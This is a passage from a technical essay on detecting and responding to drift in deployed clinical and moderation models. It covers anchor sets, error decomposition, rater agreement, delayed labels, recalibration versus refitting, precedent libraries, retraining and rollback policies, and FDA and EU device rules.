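Suppose the lung clinic has closed, raising the share of patients with low oxygen from 20 to 40 per cent, and doctors have also begun to send stable low-oxygen patients home. The model now disagrees with the doctors on 40 per cent of low-oxygen patients and, as before, on 10 per cent of the others.

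| Cases | Labels | Model's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10% |
| Old (anchor set) | Present-day | 16% |
| New (audit) | Present-day | 22% |

The rise in disagreement from 10 to 16 per cent is due to changes in the doctors' judgments, and the rise from 16 to 22 per cent to changes in the cases. The clinic's closure did not lower agreement on its own, but it does now because it doubled the number of patients for whom the model's rule is out of date.

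An anchor set works best when experts can see everything that the original expert saw, as with a slide, an X-ray or a post. Doctors who judge old patient files on paper can't see the patients, so some of their answers will differ from the original ones. To keep this difference out of the comparison, the hospital can have doctors judge the anchor files on paper when the model goes into use, and compare later paper judgments with those. It should also hide the patients' outcomes from the doctors. Doctors who see the same files every year will remember them, so the hospital should mix the old files with new ones and hold some back.

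Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a loss of performance in a similar way without asking anyone to judge old cases again. Let P be the old data and Q the new, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on input x under the old and new labels. Errors for the same x can be compared only where both periods contain such cases, so the method uses a shared mix, S, that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

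s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from more of the hard cases that the old data already contained
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], from a changed relation between input and label
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], from cases that were rare or absent in the old data

The weights that turn each data set into the shared mix again come from a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones.

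In the hospital example, low-oxygen patients make up 28 per cent of the shared mix. The three terms are 0, 8.4 and 3.6 points, which again add up to 12. The anchor set gave 6 points to the doctors and 6 to the cases. Neither result is wrong. The effect of the doctors' new rule depends on how many low-oxygen patients there are, and the methods use different numbers:

| Patient mix used to measure the doctors' change | Share with low oxygen | Due to the doctors | Due to the cases |
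|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases (anchor set) | 20% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Shared mix | 28% | 8.4 points | 3.6 points |
| New cases | 40% | 12 points | 0 points |

A hospital should therefore state which mix it used, and not read much into a small difference between the two parts.

The decomposition also counts a change in a variable the model doesn't see as a change in the relation between input and label. Cai and colleagues showed this with American census data. A model that predicted employment without knowing people's education was 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between input and label. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 per cent without any new Maryland training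 data.

Using both methods can separate the two explanations. If an epidemic makes patients sicker than their charts suggest, the second term will be large, but doctors who see the old patients' full details should judge them as before. If the labels on those anchor cases have also changed, the doctors' standards have probably changed. This works only if the anchor cases preserve the relevant context. Preserving a patient's appearance, for example, would require at least a photograph or a careful note.

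### When experts disagree with each other

If doctors admit 90 per cent of patients with a given file, a model that always recommends admission for these patients agrees with the doctors 90 per cent of the time. Two doctors chosen at random agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of such patients. A model can therefore agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other simply because it always gives the majority answer, so its higher agreement rate does not show that it makes better decisions than they do.

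Having two doctors judge part of each audit independently helps explain a fall in agreement. Suppose the admission rate for low-oxygen patients drops from 90 to 60 per cent because the staff are split. Agreement between doctors falls from 82 to 52 per cent, and the model's agreement with them falls too. If all the doctors had instead switched to the new practice and admitted only 10 per cent, they would still agree with each other 82 per cent of the time, but the model's agreement with them would fall to 10 per cent. A model could then learn the clear new rule, whereas a hospital whose staff are split may want to settle its own policy before it changes the model.

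Some audits use the majority vote of a panel, which is less noisy than one person's opinion but is also a different label. If single doctors admit 60 per cent of patients with a given file, a panel of three admits about 65 per cent of them. A hospital that switches from single doctors to panels halfway through will see the admission rate for such patients change even if its doctors' practice stays the same.

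An individual doctor can also drift, becoming stricter or more careless over months of judging audit cases. If the software assigns cases at random, each doctor's cases should be similar on average, so a doctor whose admission rate moves away from everyone else's stands out. If all the doctors drift together, comparing them won't detect it, and the hospital needs the anchor set.

### Essay scoring as a worked practice

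Testing companies have dealt with these problems for decades. They train programs to predict the score a human rater would give an essay, and they also monitor the raters. In the procedure the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has described for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, a trained rater and a program both score each essay. If the two scores are close, the rater's score stands. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

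This provides a continuous audit because every essay gets a human score. However, essays go to a second rater only when the first rater and the program disagree, so these essays are harder to score or more unusual than most. To measure how well raters agree in general, a company also needs second scores for a random sample of essays.

Simple agreement is a poor measure on a six-point scale, because a difference of one point matters less than a difference of four. The usual measure is the quadratic weighted kappa:

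κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)² C(i, j)

O(i, j) is the share of essays that got score i from the rater and j from the program, and C(i, j) is the share expected if the two scores were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS published a set of limits. Kappa between program and rater should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two raters, and the program's average score should differ from the rater's by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

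Raters drift too, and testing programmes have routines to check for it. Raters typically have to score a set of practice essays correctly before they start, and supervisors mix essays with established scores into the day's work. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which follows American pupils over many years, raters also rescore a set of answers from an earlier round, called an anchor set.

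Suppose a program learned from scores given in 2022, when raters and the program both gave 500 anchor essays an average of 3.60. Raters now give the same essays an average of 3.40. On this year's essays, raters average 3.45 and the program averages 3.70. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, this gap of 0.25 is above the ETS limit. Stricter scoring by raters, as measured on the anchor essays, accounts for 0.20 of the gap, and the new essays account for the other 0.05.

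In this case the company should probably correct the raters, not the program. A test score is supposed to mean the same thing every year, so a pupil shouldn't lose points because raters have become stricter. Retraining the program on this year's scores would close the gap, but the program would then keep applying the stricter standard. A hospital with the same figures might retrain its program if its doctors had become stricter for a good medical reason.

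### Labels that arrive late

An expert can judge a case within days, but the outcome may take much longer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers notice charges they did not make, and can last years in medicine. Banks also test and approve every new model before they use it, so confirming a problem can take six months or more. In a simulation with about 590,000 card payments, Solozobov's label-free measures again missed changes that left the inputs the same.

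A hospital can audit expert decisions to find out sooner whether the model agrees with experts, but it still needs outcomes to tell whether the model is right.

The hospital also has to wait until every patient's outcome is known before it calculates a rate. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return within 30 days, and 10 of 100 do, half of them in the first ten days. On day ten, the only known outcomes are the five returns, so the return rate among known cases is 100 per cent instead of 10. This wait adds to the time the detector needs. If CUSUM takes six weeks to collect enough evidence and each label arrives four weeks late, the alarm comes ten weeks after the change.

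Hospitals sometimes use a faster substitute, such as a billing code, a laboratory result or 30-day readmission instead of 90-day readmission. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that such substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time. A monitor can then report drift in the model when only the substitute has changed.

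### The case for valid tests in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor models with tests whose error rates are known in advance. They cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Clinicians who do check a model tend to do so by hand, irregularly and with overall averages, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a problem.

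One proposal is to test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. A performance test can check whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance since release, or whether it is now below a fixed minimum. A third test is based on which patients the model gets wrong, and can detect that errors have moved from one group to another while average performance stays the same.

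The argument for fixed error rates is persuasive, but most of the tests that Dolin and colleagues list are designed for a single comparison, so a hospital that repeats them every month runs into the false alarms described above. They mention methods for repeated use but do not build their proposal on them. They also recommend the tolerance test for showing that performance has held up, although the test starts by assuming that it has. A hospital that audits only 20 cases would miss a fall from 90 to 85 per cent agreement about 83 times in 100. To show that a model is still good enough, the hospital should start by assuming that performance has fallen too far and test whether the data disprove that. This takes more cases, but a model would no longer pass just because the audit was too small to detect a fall.

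Dolin and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. Labels are scarce, and choosing the most informative cases to label is promising but little explored for this purpose. Slow declines are hard to detect with limited data. Attributing a change to its cause is harder still, because standard tests compare whole distributions rather than the relation between input and label. Identifying which patients are affected perhaps requires the most labels. To detect a fall from 90 to 85 per cent in each of ten groups, a hospital needs about 2,500 audited cases instead of 250, and more if it corrects for running ten tests.

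Small hospitals may not have that many suitable patients. Davis and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could monitor models together through the networks they already use to exchange records. Pooling works well if a change affects every hospital, but it can miss a change at just one. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 25 cases each and agreement falls from 90 to 60 per cent at one of them. The pooled figure falls only to 87 per cent, and a 250-case audit has about an even chance of detecting the drop.

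## Updating the model after a change

Suppose an audit and an anchor set have shown that doctors now decide some cases differently, and for good reasons. The hospital then has several years of decisions made under the old practice and a few weeks of decisions made under the new one. It has to choose which records to use and how much of the model to change.

### How much old data to keep

Old records make an estimate less noisy but pull it towards the old practice. Take patients with one particular file, and suppose the doctors' admission rate for them changes by d every month. The hospital estimates the current rate by averaging the last m months. Those records are on average about m/2 months old, so the estimate is off by about dm/2. If one month's estimate has variance v, the average over m months has variance v/m. The expected squared error is therefore roughly

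(dm/2)² + v/m

Its derivative, d²m/2 − v/m², is zero when m is the cube root of 2v/d². With 100 such patients a month and an admission rate near 50 per cent, v is 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. If the rate moves by one percentage point a month, the best window is the cube root of 50, or about 3.7 months:

| Window | Error from outdated records | Error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
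| 1 month | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 months | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 3.7 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

Any window between two and six months comes within about half a point of the best result, which helps because the hospital will know only roughly how fast the drift is. The best window would lengthen to 17 months if the drift were ten times slower, and shorten to 1.7 months if the hospital had ten times as many patients.

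The hospital can also keep all its records and halve their weight every h months. Under steady drift, this gives the same lag and noise as an equal-weight window of about 2.9h months. A window of 3.7 months matches a half-life of 1.3 months, and the four-month half-life that suited Stanford's order recommender matches a window of 11.5 months.

Son, Bankes and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024). Developers often train these models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the one they prefer. Son and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by a factor that shrinks with the pair's age, so that recent preferences count for more. In tests with simulated changes in preference, this worked better than weighting all pairs equally.

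The formula for the best window assumes steady drift. After an abrupt change of size J, the best estimate is a weighted average of the old rate and the rate in the new records. If the hospital knows the old rate exactly, the weight on the old rate should be v/(v + J²), where v is the variance of an estimate from the new records alone. With 100 new cases, this weight is about half if the rate has moved by 5 points, but less than 3 per cent if it has moved by 30. After a large change, the hospital should discard the older records for the affected patients almost at once.

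Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, compared training windows of 2,700 and 4,000 records on data streams that change over time. The longer window raised their score, essentially the number of correct predictions, by an average of 3,120 on four streams. It lowered the score by an average of 43,507 on two streams of insect-sensor data, which change often and average about 404,000 cases. The researchers attribute the loss to the longer window covering more of the change.

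### Recalibrating or refitting

Recalibration adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model itself. A common form converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by *b*, adds *a*, and converts the result back to a probability. The hospital only has to estimate these two numbers, or just *a* in the simplest version, so a few hundred recent decisions may be enough. Refitting estimates all the model's parameters again and needs many more decisions.

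Recalibration that adjusts only a can correct the model's average output but leave its outputs for individual groups wrong. In the home-monitoring example, the old model outputs 90 per cent for low-oxygen patients and 10 per cent for the others, but the doctors now admit 60 and 10 per cent. Adjusting only a makes the average output match the new overall admission rate of 20 per cent, but the outputs become 81 per cent for low-oxygen patients and 5 per cent for the others. Adjusting b as well gives the correct 60 and 10 per cent.

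Even then, the model's recommendations do not change, because 60 per cent is still above 50. Suppose a third of low-oxygen patients are stable and can be identified from their files. The doctors now send all the stable patients home and still admit 90 per cent of the rest, which gives the 60 per cent average. The old model was not trained to distinguish the two groups and gives them the same output, so adjusting its outputs cannot separate them. Recalibration leaves agreement at 84 per cent, while a refitted model that uses the evidence of stability reaches 91 per cent.

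Clinical studies broadly support this, although they mostly concern models that predict outcomes. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy et al., 2019) introduced a test that selects the simplest adequate update. In simulations, the test usually recommended no update or a modest recalibration when only the mix of patients had changed, and a correction to the intercept *a* when the outcome had become more or less common. It recommended refitting when the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. These updates calibrated the model at least as well as more complex ones. With small samples of real admissions to American veterans' hospitals, however, the test sometimes chose a simpler update than later performance justified.

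Guo and co-workers (2021) systematically reviewed 15 studies of clinical models whose performance changed over time. Calibration deteriorated in 11 of the studies, while the ability to rank patients by risk deteriorated in only three. The remedies generally preserved calibration but preserved ranking less consistently. Recalibration is therefore a sensible first step for a hospital that shows doctors a probability, but a weaker remedy for a model that has to reproduce decisions under a new rule.

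A hospital may be unable to update a commercial model itself. Davis and colleagues point out that the licence may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and that the supplier's documentation may not be detailed enough to repeat the training. The hospital can then only switch the model off or wait for the supplier to update it.

### Continual fine-tuning and forgetting

Continual fine-tuning trains the existing model a little more whenever new records arrive. It takes less computation than training from scratch, but the loss on the new records doesn't penalize changes to the model's decisions on other cases. If the latest batch contains mostly influenza patients, the updates that improve the model on influenza can make it worse on broken bones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

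One remedy, replay, mixes old records into each new batch. Another, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered on the old data:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, Fᵢ measures how sensitive the old predictions were to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

After concept drift, the model has to forget part of what it learned, and both remedies can hinder this. If half the low-oxygen patients in a batch carry labels from the old practice and half from the new, the model learns an admission rate of 75 per cent, which matches neither practice. Replay is safe for broken bones but not for low-oxygen patients, unless the hospital first relabels their old records. DAgger has the same problem because it adds the expert's new answers to all the earlier ones. Sometimes older records are hardly necessary. The Ukrainian model trained only on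 wartime decisions did slightly better on pre-war cases than the one trained on pre-war cases.

Relabelling is easy if the new rule is explicit and the old files contain everything it uses. When the threshold for hypertension fell to 130/80, a program could have relabelled every recorded blood pressure without asking a doctor. If the rule calls for judgment, experts have to review the affected cases. This takes less work than labelling a new data set if they can find those cases efficiently.

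### A moderation system that updates its precedents

Another approach keeps the experts' rule outside the model, where people can edit it. Putting revised guidelines in a language model's prompt does this, with the mixed results described earlier. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, use a library of past moderation decisions instead. They worked on the system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. It judges a new post as follows:

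1. A language model extracts the passages most relevant to a possible violation, the main claim, the topic and subtopic, and the style of expression.
2. A second model turns this description into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar lists.
3. The program finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
4. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs from case to case.
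5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies to vote, a human moderator decides.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library by keyword and by similarity to a few example posts. They then correct the labels of the cases the new policy affects, and neither model has to learn anything new.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators sorted into four levels of risk. They then changed the labels of 10,000 posts by introducing exemptions, such as one for posts that only give legal information. The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged over the four levels. Precision is the share of a method's labels that were right, and recall is the share of posts at each level that the method found. Class-RAG is an earlier system that combines a fine-tuned classifier with retrieved examples.

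| Method | Precision, old policy | Recall, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8 | 49.8 | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12. However, Lu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, and the scores suggest they did not. A model that was right about 77 per cent of posts and kept following the old policy would still be right about 77 per cent of the four-fifths whose labels stayed the same, or 62 per cent of all posts. It would also be right about a few of the changed posts, where its old mistake had become the right answer. The reported scores are close to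 this total. The comparison is therefore good evidence that updating the library works, but not that it works better than retraining.

The library also has to stay large and balanced. The system's macro-F1 fell from 83.8 to 64.0 with 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, and to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, because labels with more cases tend to get more votes. Exemptions that move thousands of cases into the "safe" category can create such an imbalance, so moderators may have to add cases as well as relabel them. If a new rule depends on something the first model does not extract, such as who wrote the post, relabelling cannot help, because posts that fall on different sides of the rule may look the same to the system.

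### When not to adapt

Retraining on corrupted inputs can damage a good model. Suppose a software update starts recording oxygen saturation as 0.94 instead of 94, and the model treats every patient as dangerously short of oxygen. Its agreement with the doctors collapses, although their practice has not changed. A model retrained on these records would fail again once engineers repaired the data feed. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, therefore recommend that a team of clinicians and technical staff track planned software changes. The team can then remap the inputs before a model fails.

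A model updated in response to a temporary shock may not be ready until the shock is over. If wards are full for three months, and the hospital needs six weeks to detect the change and six more to collect records and test a new model, the new model goes into use just as beds become free. It is usually better to send the affected patients to doctors without a model recommendation than to update the model.

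If the experts have become worse, retraining makes the model agree with them again but also makes its decisions worse. Before retraining, the hospital needs evidence of whether the doctors' new decisions are better, such as patient outcomes, trial results, or at least an explanation from the doctors that others can check. In the meantime, it should keep the old model and its training records in case it needs them.

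### Choosing between retraining, alerting and rolling back

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that chooses the remedy automatically. The program requests labels for a small random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is below a set threshold, the program uses minor remedies such as recalibration. If it is above the threshold, the program passes cases to people and schedules a rollback to an earlier version or a full retraining. The paper assigns each remedy a cost in arbitrary units: 0.2 for recalibration, 1.5 for rollback and 12 for retraining.

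They tested the program on images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, with a threshold of 20 per cent error:

| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Time steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| The program without the error limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| The full program | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

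Comparing the last two rows is most informative because the fresh labels account for much of the difference. The cost ranking depends on the assumed prices. The images differed mainly in how each hospital had prepared them, so this was also a test of covariate shift, not of a change in expert practice.

Sadeghian and colleagues studied a policy that retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70 per cent of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has clearly fallen. If drift is suspected but not all of these conditions are met, the policy alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles a fifth of new cases, then all of them while the old model is scored in the background. The policy rolls back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if it does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the inputs look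 corrupted.

They compared this with six simpler policies on eight real data streams, including electricity prices and flight delays, and on five streams with artificial changes. None of the streams contained expert decisions. Each policy gained one point for each correct prediction and lost points for each retraining, alert and rollback.

The three-way policy did not always perform best, although the researchers had expected it to. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain on a schedule or to retrain whenever the detector signalled. When retraining counted for more, the three-way policy beat both of these policies, as well as doing nothing, on four streams, each within a limited range. On forest cover data, for example, it won when one retraining counted as much as roughly 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions.

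The evidence for rollback was also weak. In 22 of 30 runs on flight data with subtle corruption that the input check missed, the policy rolled back after the corruption began. Its score, measured as correct predictions minus penalties, was still about 25,800 lower than that of retraining after every signal. Removing the trial period, which also ruled out rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams when the penalty for retraining was small. The trials had rejected many new models that would have been improvements.

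These results are evidence against excessive caution, but they are not conclusive for hospitals. The score weights all mistakes equally, and a policy that retrains frequently replaces a bad model quickly. A hospital updates rarely, so a bad version could stay in use for months. The policy also needs at least 1,890 labelled cases for training and 900 for the two trial stages. Collecting them would take about 70 weeks at 40 audited patients a week.

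Two other findings are easier to apply. Before the change in the streams with artificial changes, the three-way policy retrained between an eighth and a third as often as a policy that retrained on every signal. A later experiment showed why a pause after corruption should end when the inputs are clean again instead of after a fixed time. Real drift followed soon after the corruption, and the policy with a fixed pause was still paused in all 30 runs. The policy that paused only until the inputs were clean had resumed in all of them and was 4.5 points more accurate overall. Sadeghian and colleagues designed that stream to produce the problem, so the size of the gain means little.

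In tests of 21 settings, such as the length of the trial, 10 had opposite effects on different groups of streams. A hospital should therefore replay its own past records through an update policy before relying on it.

### Rules on updating medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan is optional, but a manufacturer that has one can retrain a model within the plan's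 limits without a new application.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. Under the Act, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

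Advance approval suits routine retraining, in which the manufacturer follows a fixed procedure to retrain the model on newer records. It is less useful when a trial overturns a treatment or a committee redefines a disease, because the manufacturer would have had to describe the change before anyone knew of it.
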